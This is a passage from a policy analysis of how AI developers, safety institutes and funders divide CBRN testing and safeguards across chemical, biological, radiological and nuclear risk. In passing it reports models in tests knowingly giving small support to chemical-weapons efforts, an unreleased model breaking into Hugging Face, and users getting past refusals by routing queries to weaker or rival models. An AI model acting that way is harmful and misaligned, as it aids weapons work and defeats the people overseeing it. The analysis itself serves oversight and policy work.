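The "measurable" criterion can become circular, because a company may not track a risk for lack of a test, and then not build the test because it isn't tracking the risk. OpenAI's promise to develop tests for its research categories should prevent this. OpenAI also promised to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible", so outsiders can check whether any appear for nuclear and radiological risk.

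"Net new" is very flexible, since almost any useful advice makes something a little cheaper. But the fixed 2021 baseline has an advantage. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's models, every release could look like a small step even as the total help grew large.

OpenAI asks whether severe harm is plausible but not how likely it is, which is the biggest omission. It also doesn't ask how much existing controls reduce the harm or how much work others are already doing. A company can use a pass-or-fail screen to choose which domains to watch, but not to decide how many people to assign to each.

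### Biology tests that stand in for chemistry

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities together, with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would stop further development until it had worked out which safeguards were good enough.

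OpenAI says in a footnote that it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but will prioritize biology tests and use them as indicators for the whole category. The one reason it gives is that biological threats could be more severe. That is a reason to spend more on biology tests, but not to use them as a proxy for chemical risk.

The proxy can go wrong in two ways:

- If a model is strong in biology and weak in chemistry, OpenAI adds chemistry safeguards that it may not need, and some chemists get refusals for no reason.
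- If a model is weak in biology and strong in chemistry, OpenAI may release it without safeguards that it does need.

The second error is now unlikely for the most capable general models, which tend to be good at both biology and chemistry and often have the safeguards already. It is a bigger danger for small models and for models trained further on chemistry. It could also matter at the Critical threshold, where the only example of a new threat is biological and the clause on working without human help covers only biology.

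Anthropic has relied on biology in much the same way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a table of evidence on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" in which every test is biological: a planning trial, questioning by biosecurity specialists, virology tasks, a virology exam and a set of laboratory biology questions. Anthropic also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which they must prove works on eight harmful questions, all about biology. Its classifiers are supposed to stop help with chemical weapons too, but neither the capability tests nor the reward scheme measures how well they do so.

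According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), another Anthropic report from that month found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts in tests where the models operated a computer. This shows little about uplift, because the help was small. But a developer that tested only whether its model answers biology questions would have missed the problem. By April, Anthropic had two chemical weapons specialists testing Mythos Preview, a modest improvement.

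### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two events had prompted the decision, neither of them related to CBRN. OpenAI's Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* begins with the same two events.

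As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its framework. The company was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra* (September 1), and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) arranges the company's safeguards by stage of development. The 2025 division between tracked and research categories therefore still seems to apply.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats CBRN as one category, but its Preparedness Framework has thresholds for only two of the four domains. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

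The rewrite could also change how much effort CBRN gets overall. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power. Cyber risk and misbehaving models now need a lot of attention and resources, and a small chemistry or radiological programme is easy to cut. When the new version appears, the main things to check are whether chemistry has its own tests and whether OpenAI still treats radiological and nuclear risk as one research topic.

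### Google's lower level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks under one critical level. A model reaches that level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 adds a lower "tracked" level for a material risk of CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Both definitions use a world without generative AI as the baseline for judging the model's help, and neither gives a number of deaths.

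At either level, Google must review the remaining risk and judge it acceptable before releasing a model externally. Only the critical level requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google also sets early alerts for the critical level and recommends a minimum security standard for the model's weights.

The lower level could make the most difference for chemical and radiological risk, where most attacks would fall short of severe harm. If Google found a gain in beginners' radiological plans like the one Amazon found, it could conclude that its model had reached the tracked level, and would then have to reduce the risk before release. Under OpenAI's framework, no threshold would apply to such a gain. The lower level lets a company take smaller attacks seriously without treating them as equal to a pandemic.

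Google still uses one lower level for four very different types of weapon, so if it announced that a model had reached that level, outsiders would not know which domain was responsible.

Google also considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and its safeguards can be weaker where attempts are rare. This is sensible if the company monitors every domain equally closely. But a company that monitors only biology will find few attempts in chemistry, and could wrongly conclude that chemistry needs less protection.

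### Anthropic's move from four domains to two

Anthropic's main safety policy no longer has a threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The protections it introduced with Opus 4 that May covered all four types of weapon. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons.

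Anthropic explained in a footnote that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas limited access to materials holds back radiological and nuclear ones. This argument is weaker for states than for terrorists, and the current policy has no nuclear equivalent of the 2025 threshold for state programmes. Anthropic still works on nuclear risk with the US Department of Energy and has a nuclear classifier that it built with the government, but the policy has no threshold that a model's nuclear abilities could cross.

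The two remaining thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

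CB-2 is in practice a biological threshold, because it only covers weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as Covid-19. No plausible chemical attack would do nearly that much harm, so a model could be very good at designing new chemical weapons without reaching the threshold.

Anthropic openly puts biology first, giving priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It argues that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities time to notice. This is reasonable for catastrophes on that scale, but one chemical attack could easily exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic covers definitions like California's in a separate compliance framework.

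In February, Anthropic said that it automatically gave stronger protections to any model as capable as Opus 4, and kept expensive human trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. This is a good way to divide effort, because a test is more useful when its result could change a decision. The drawback is that the public had no new uplift figures for the strongest models until Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trial.

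In its review of the September decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, and asked the company to develop new tests with outside organisations. Anthropic now most needs evidence about whether its models can help experts, since it already assumes that its best models can help people with basic training.

### Six developers compared

Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, covers only chemical and biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise assessed biological and chemical risk together in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It sorted models into green, yellow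 and red zones, and could not rule out that most belonged in yellow.

| Developer | Domains with a threshold | How it tests them | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical, together | Biology tests stand for both | Safeguards before release at High, a halt in development at Critical |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | All four together, at two levels | Tests based on its own attack scenarios | A risk review before release, plus a safety case at the upper level |
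| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Biological and chemical together, at two levels | Mostly biology tests, with some expert probing in chemistry | Classifiers, vetted exemptions and stronger security |
| Amazon (2025) | All four, together | Human trials in all four, plus question sets in biology and chemistry | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Meta (2025) | Biological and chemical | Tests based on specific attack scenarios | No release at High, a halt in development at Critical |
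| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Biological and chemical, together | Mainly question sets | Stronger safeguards in the yellow zone, suspension in the red |

Four of the six developers have no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon has the strongest published evidence across the domains, and the one problem it found was in a domain that most of the others leave out. Having thresholds for all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) doesn't guarantee that a developer will test each one. Amazon's framework would have permitted much less testing than the company did.

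### What refusals cost

How much a safeguard disrupts harmless use depends largely on how many harmless questions people ask about the subject. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless question in 500, and users ask five million harmless questions about biology, three million about chemistry and 20,000 about nuclear weapons each day. It would wrongly block 10,000 questions a day about biology, 6,000 about chemistry and 40 about nuclear weapons. These numbers are invented, but the real differences are probably also large.

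Nuclear safeguards therefore block few harmless questions by mistake, and a company could reasonably use them even if it thought the risk was small. Chemistry safeguards block many more. In the example, adding them to the biology safeguards increases the number of wrongly blocked questions by 60%. A company should want good evidence before it accepts that increase, and it can get such evidence only from a chemistry test.

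Stricter protections have already annoyed users in biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers sent many biology questions to the older Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. An answer from a weaker model is better than none, but a scientist paying for the best model may still switch to a competitor.

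Exemptions are one way to reduce the classifiers' burden on legitimate users. In February, Anthropic said that up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company could be exempt, and that a few hundred other people had exemptions. Users of its products for classified US government networks could also be exempt. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to request exemptions for individual employees who need them. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a similar programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

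Exemptions cost money too, because someone has to check who the users are and watch for stolen accounts. They suit large companies with a legal department, but a student, a small laboratory or a researcher in a poor country may have an equally good reason to ask and no easy way to prove it. Over-refusal then mostly hinders people the developer is unlikely to hear from.

### What observed misuse shows

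Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, and records of misuse add evidence of what people actually try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases.

| Research | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, planned for a military institute | Blocked the requests, but the platform sent refused questions to other companies' models |
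| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Allowed a complete grant application, written in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins, with medical aims | Mostly allowed the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed the work |

Anthropic doesn't accuse these scientists of intending harm or consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat. All five projects could have had peaceful uses. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

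The users in these cases were trained scientists, often with state support, so a developer would do better to test whether a model speeds up expert work and to find out who is behind an account than to run another trial with beginners.

Classifiers were least useful against expert work that was also legitimate research. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop beginners from making known weapons, so the two toxin projects, in which specialists studied new compounds, went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect such users' intent, and that the safest way to offer these abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It also wants companies to keep enough data to spot misuse. In February, it had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards because it hadn't found the results useful enough, but the September cases are a good reason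 to reconsider that decision.

Users can also get around a refusal. The platform in the first case sent blocked questions to more permissive models, and its operator returned within days of being banned. The bird flu researcher used older Anthropic models with weaker protections. A safeguard on the best model therefore prevents only the harm that model could add beyond what the next one available could do. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the weaker models had provided only limited help, so the safeguard was still of some use.

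The report has sections on seven kinds of misuse, but none on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. People may still be trying to misuse AI in those domains. Anthropic has put most of its weapons safeguards into biology, so that is where it is most likely to notice misuse. The two toxin cases also fall partly under chemistry.

To compare domains fairly, a company has to account for how likely it was to detect each case. Suppose it finds 20 worrying cases in biology, where it detects half of them, and two in chemistry, where it detects one in 20. The best estimate is 40 cases in each domain, but a company looking only at the raw counts could easily believe that biology had ten times as many. Before using misuse data to move staff, it should spend a little on monitoring the neglected domains, perhaps by having a specialist search a random sample of conversations in each.

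That monitoring should also look for help with procurement, as a case outside biology shows. A user in Russia had Claude find intermediaries in other countries and draft purchase requests that hid the real buyer, to get around European trade controls. None of the goods Anthropic lists were nuclear. But getting material is the main obstacle to a nuclear or radiological weapon, so this sort of help could matter more than any answer about physics. Each request looked like routine office work, so a classifier trained on questions about weapons would probably miss it.

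Observed misuse should therefore change a developer's methods more than its ranking of the domains. The September cases support moving some biology funding from trials with beginners to account checks and tests of expert work. They don't show that chemistry should get less money, and they provide very little evidence of how likely an attack is.

### Signs of a bad division

A safeguard without a corresponding test is a warning sign, especially if it blocks many harmless questions. Anthropic's chemistry protections came close to this in February 2026, because they applied to every chemist using its best models while all the listed tests were in biology. A missing test matters less for nuclear weapons, because a classifier there inconveniences few people.

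A test without a stated consequence can waste just as much effort. Anthropic said it reported scores on a virology exam to show the trend, although every model already beat human experts on it. The scores may be useful to researchers, but no score would change what the company did. Its planning trial did have a threshold, an uplift of 2.8 times. Opus 4 scored below it, at 2.53, but Anthropic applied stronger protections anyway. It was right to be cautious, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the score.

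A threshold can also offer less protection against chemical risk than its heading suggests. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold mentions chemical weapons but requires harm on the scale of Covid-19. OpenAI has a combined biological and chemical category but relies only on biology tests for it.

Leaving a domain out can be a good decision if the company gives its reason and says what would change its mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given at least part of a reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. Neither has named an event that would lead it to include them again, such as a state losing control of its nuclear material or a trial showing that AI helps smugglers. Without such a trigger, a company has no particular reason to reconsider, and a decision that was sensible in 2025 can stay in place long after the facts have changed.

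## How governments and safety institutes divide the work

A government should usually spend its limited testing time on work that companies can't do, even if that work addresses a smaller risk than the ones companies already test for. Economists call this comparative advantage. Each party should take the work for which it gives up the least, even if one party is better at everything.

Suppose a company's team can run four good biology tests a month but no nuclear ones, because it has no access to classified information. A government team can run either five biology tests or two nuclear ones in the same time. If both teams work on biology, they produce nine biology tests and no nuclear ones. If the government team switches to nuclear work, they produce four biology tests and two nuclear ones. The switch gives up the fifth to ninth biology tests, which would probably find less than the first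 four.

Moving staff to nuclear testing is a mistake if AI adds nothing to nuclear risk, because the tests would be useless, however hard they are to run. A government therefore needs a rough estimate of how severe each risk is and how much AI adds to it before it reassigns anyone.

A government also needs to distinguish work that companies can't do from work they could do but don't. For example, most developers could test their models properly for chemical risk, but they rely on biology tests instead. The government can have its own chemists do this testing, or it can press the companies to do it and keep its chemists for secret work.

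No company can independently check its own results in any domain, so an institute has good reason to repeat some biology tests even though companies are competent at them. An institute can also compare unreleased models from rival companies, which don't normally show them to each other.

### What only a government can test

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they have never seen a government file. A company that wrote a difficult question about warheads and its correct answer might be creating secret information. If it used only public sources, it couldn't be sure of the answer, and the people who know aren't allowed to confirm it. The company therefore can't write or grade the decisive tests.

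Much biological knowledge is published in journals. Companies can hire virologists, and universities can run trials with volunteers. Governments still have some advantages, including high-security laboratories, intelligence about attackers and records of old weapons programmes.

Chemical risk falls between nuclear and biological risk. Anyone can look up the hazards of industrial chemicals, but governments keep some knowledge of military agents secret, and their defence laboratories have the most experience with those agents. The science of radiological weapons is mostly public, but the location and protection of the strongest radioactive sources are sensitive.

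| Domain | What companies and outside scientists can do | What a government should take on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Build classifiers, monitor accounts | Write and grade tests of weapons knowledge |
| Chemical | Test general chemistry and laboratory skill | Test knowledge of military agents, advise on which questions matter |
| Biological | Run most benchmarks and human trials | Check companies' results, supply intelligence about attackers |
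| Radiological | Run planning studies, as Amazon did | Secure the sources, judge whether a plan would get past the guards |

### The nuclear classifier that Anthropic and NNSA built

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from getting them. In April 2024 its specialists began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

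After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier.

Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its real data with the other. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the process.

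The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The test's only errors were missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were therefore weapons queries, so a test of 300 prompts would have had only about 80 harmless ones. By the rule of three, zero errors on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true error rate of almost 4% on such prompts.

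Dangerous prompts are also much rarer in real traffic than in a test made up mostly of them. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear topics, and ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 1,010 flags. More than 99% would be false alarms, so the company would need a second check.

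Anthropic found this sort of problem when it began using the classifier. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic didn't say how often this happened. The classifier also caught some of the company's testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid.

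At first the classifier covered only a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Outsiders can't check several things that matter more than the headline accuracy:

- whether NNSA's list covers the right subjects
- how difficult the test prompts were
- how much dangerous help, if any, NNSA got from the model during its year of testing
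- how many real conversations the classifier flags, and how many of those are harmless

The best-known criticism of the project stems from the third gap. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

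Khlaaf is right that a high detection rate doesn't show there was much risk. But even without secret information, a model that explains the public physics and engineering well could save time for a state that has nuclear material but too few engineers. The classifier can also identify people looking for help, whether or not the model could have given it. It is a reasonable safeguard mainly because it is cheap and inconveniences few people.

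Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A few cleared specialists could then help protect every major model, which would be a much better use of their time than answering one company's questions.

The arrangement also depends on good relations between one company and one government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy then reviewed all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The dispute was not about whether the classifier worked. Cooperation on nuclear risk seems to have continued, but a government that wants this kind of safeguard to last should build it with several companies.

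### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, including former weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists three factors it considers when choosing what to study: whether the risk is severe or threatens national security, whether advanced AI would make it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to work on the solution, a test close to comparative advantage.

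Britain's AI Security Institute works on chemical and biological risk together. When the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers named chemical and biological weapons among its main concerns and announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, does not list radiological or nuclear weapons among the domains it tests. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratories may do that testing in secret, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone does.

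Unlike most developers, the institute tests chemistry directly. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models were well ahead of these experts in biology and catching up quickly in chemistry, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

The institute also ran a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set compared with those using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that would mean 54% of the AI group did. Because the study assessed written instructions, it is better evidence about planning than about laboratory skill.

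The AI Security Institute publishes much more about cybersecurity than about chemical and biological risk. Between January and October 2026, it published at least eight blog posts mainly about cyber capabilities or defence, and two under its chemical and biological heading, both on October 26 and both about biology. The imbalance in its actual work is probably smaller, because it keeps many of its chemical and biological results private.

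Those two posts are good examples of work that chatbot companies have little reason to do. They concern specialised biological models, many of which come from universities. In one, the institute found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for protein models that anyone can download, though further training might undo it. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

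Recruitment limits how far and how quickly the AI Security Institute can shift its effort, for example by adding a nuclear team. In its June 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, the institute described its chemical and biological team as small. The new manager would help decide which projects to start and stop, and would work with Dstl, the health security agency and the Ministry of Defence. Candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years to get the required security clearance, and some may need a higher level, which typically requires about ten years' residence.

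### The American centre and the Department of Energy

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2025 the Commerce Department told it to lead unclassified AI tests, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as example subjects. Testing AI for nuclear risk was left mainly to NNSA and the national laboratories. This division makes sense because the Department of Energy (2025) says its work against weapons of mass destruction depends on those laboratories' expertise.

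In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had run more than 40 evaluations by then, and companies also supply it with versions that have weaker safeguards (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, so people with secret knowledge can question a model without revealing their questions to its developer (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026).

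The centre made its clearest choice between domains in its partnership with Scale AI. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, a Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The choice fits comparative advantage well, because developers were neglecting chemistry and the government had specialists who could advise on the benchmark questions.

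The resulting benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They typically got around 50% right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A company could have found this out itself, but it would first have needed a chemistry test.

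The centre is in a weak position to do much more. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November the centre was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Doing so could weaken the centre's ability to judge companies' models independently, which is its main advantage over them.

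In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers than the British or American bodies, which depend largely on companies' cooperation. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and propose fines. These powers apply from August 2026.

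The office buys much of its expertise. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. One of its six lots covered CBRN, and the others covered subjects including cyberattacks and loss of control. Because CBRN is a single lot, the split between the four weapons will depend on later contracts and on the winning bidder's specialists. If most of them are biologists, Europe will probably test biology and label the work CBRN, as the companies tend to do.

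The office should use its powers where there is the least voluntary testing. It could ask each developer for its chemistry test results, or why it has none, without having to write any test questions itself. It is poorly placed to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, because France is the only EU member that has them and is unlikely to share design secrets with a regulator.

### Testing models or strengthening physical controls

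An AI safety institute can only test models and advise, but its government can also pay for guards, inspectors and disease surveillance. Ministers therefore have to decide whether to spend additional money on the institute or on these other measures.

Suppose the yearly risk from some weapon was 100 units before AI, and AI has added 25. One project would remove 20% of the risk AI adds, which is 5 units. Another would tighten physical controls and remove 10% of the total risk, which is 12.5 units, so the controls are the better choice. The two projects would remove the same amount if AI had added 100 units, doubling the original risk, and the AI project would remove more if AI had added more than that.

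Physical controls also work whichever model an attacker uses, including models that anyone can download. In late 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard on the best closed model may therefore give a government only a few months before attackers can get similar help from an open model.

The case for controls is strongest for radiological weapons, because nobody can steal a source that has been removed, even with good advice from a chatbot. NNSA has been removing caesium irradiators, which hospitals and laboratories use to treat blood and other materials with radiation, and recently added Oklahoma to the list of states that have none left.

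The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar argument about chemistry and biology in a 2024 report on AI and CBRN, which President Biden's 2023 order had required. The department warned that known gaps in American chemical and biological security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intentional or accidental. Congress had let the main federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants expire in 2023. The order is no longer in force, but it is still true that better tests of chatbots can't make up for missing controls on chemicals.

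Biology needs both because AI can weaken the controls. Researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening programs missed them, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The commission, a US panel, says the country has "woefully underinvested" in its capacity to evaluate such risks, and points out that no federal rule requires developers to test for biological risk before release. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the commission also calls for spending on disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

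Testing is most valuable when governments can use the results to decide which control to strengthen. For instance, if models became much better at advising on chemical production but no better at helping people get the ingredients, governments would have reason to monitor large purchases of those ingredients more closely. Much of the value of testing is lost when an institute sends its results only to AI companies.

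### States and smaller groups

Governments also have to worry about other states. Safeguards on American chatbots are a weak defence against a state, which can download an open model or train its own. An intelligence agency is more likely than a company to know whether a foreign laboratory belongs to a weapons programme.

*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the US Department of War, covering both states and non-state groups. It draws on five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterring CBRN attacks. Testing chatbots could not answer some of its questions, such as how AI affects arms races, crisis management and deterrence, particularly between the United States and China. The agenda shows what defence planners don't know, but it gives little help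 in deciding how much to spend on each domain.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, describes exercises built around a scenario involving AI and a virus. Its proposals are more practical. The capabilities it recommends for the US government include proliferation monitoring, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Few of these are jobs for an AI testing institute.

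A government should therefore make its intelligence and defence agencies mainly responsible for state threats, and its AI institute should support them by testing whether models help trained experts. These tests matter most for nuclear weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute also needs to test whether models help beginners.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review gives priority to chemical and biological defence, as Hersman and Nelson noted in TIME. If the AI institute has the same priorities as the defence ministry, both could neglect nuclear and radiological questions about AI.

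### Does secrecy protect weak work?

Secret tests can be poorly made, because outside scientists can't challenge them and staff have less reason to be careful when nobody will read their work. An institute might have written 20 easy questions, graded the answers carelessly and reported that a model was safe. Secrecy can also hide the fact that nobody is testing models at all, which is a real possibility for nuclear risk in countries that say nothing about such tests.

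Officials can reply that publishing the questions could help an attacker by showing which details matter. Developers might also train their models on the questions, deliberately or not, which would spoil the test. Scale kept the DualChem data private to prevent this. Disclosing questions about nuclear weapons could also be a crime.

The reply justifies hiding the questions and answers, but very little else. An institute can safely publish most of the other details that developers should report under the STREAM standard, such as the number of questions and how experts scored. The British institute already publishes some of these details for chemistry and biology, though its research agenda leaves out all details of its "dual-use science" work. The American centre's decision to stop publishing research is much harder to defend, since the centre had published before without revealing its tests.

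For the secret part, a government can find reviewers who have clearance and no stake in the result. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so British weapons scientists could check an American test of an AI model for nuclear risk, and American scientists could check a British one. The reviewers could then publish a statement on the test, as STREAM suggests for sensitive details. This is weaker than open review, but much better than asking the public to trust the people who wrote the test.

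### Questions for judging an institute's plan

- **Could a company do this just as well?** A wish to check the company's results independently is a good answer. Having already hired the biologists isn't.
- **Which domains does the plan leave out, and who covers them?** "The nuclear laboratories do that" is acceptable if those laboratories confirm it.
- **Do the graders know the right answers?** For nuclear weapons, this means people with clearance and weapons experience. For chemistry, it means chemists.
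- **Who will act on a bad result?** The plan should name a company, regulator or ministry, and say what it could do before the model's release.
- **Did anyone compare testing with physical controls?** The comparison can be rough, but an institute that never makes it will always recommend more testing.
- **Does the plan cover trained experts and states as well as beginners?** If it doesn't, another agency should be responsible for them.
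- **Who outside the institute has seen the secret work?** If the answer is nobody, a finding that a model is safe deserves little weight.
- **Could the work survive a resignation or a political dispute?** A test that depends on one director, one company or one cleared specialist may not exist next year.

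## How funders judge which domain is neglected

Foundations can fund almost anything that reduces CBRN risk, and many therefore look for neglected problems, on the theory that other donors have already taken the best opportunities in a crowded field. To judge which domain is neglected, a funder has to estimate how much effort each one already gets, and the estimate depends heavily on what the funder counts as effort.

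### Counting the right money

Government spending on nuclear weapons is a poor measure of how neglected nuclear risk is, because most of it builds and maintains arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed countries spent $119 billion in 2025, according to figures from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) reported in Sharing4Good's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. A funder who counted this money as work against proliferation would underestimate how neglected nuclear risk is.

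A new missile submarine does very little to stop a terrorist group from getting a bomb, with or without help from AI, even if nuclear arsenals prevent war by deterring enemies, as governments would argue. NationofChange's *Nuclear powers spend record billions on weapons* (2026) reports that, according to ICAN, three years of this spending could have ended world hunger. That comparison shows how large the arsenals are, but no foundation can redirect the money.

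A more useful count includes only work that could prevent the harm the funder has in mind. For an AI safety funder, that harm might be AI helping someone to get or build a weapon. Far less money goes to preventing this, and budgets rarely list it separately. For a sense of scale, CBRN was one of six subjects in the EU's €9 million tender for help with AI safety.

The treaty bodies' budgets are easier to find. The figures below come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), a budget decision (OPCW, 2025) and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA, 2024).

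| Body | Yearly budget | Amount for verification |
|---|---|---|
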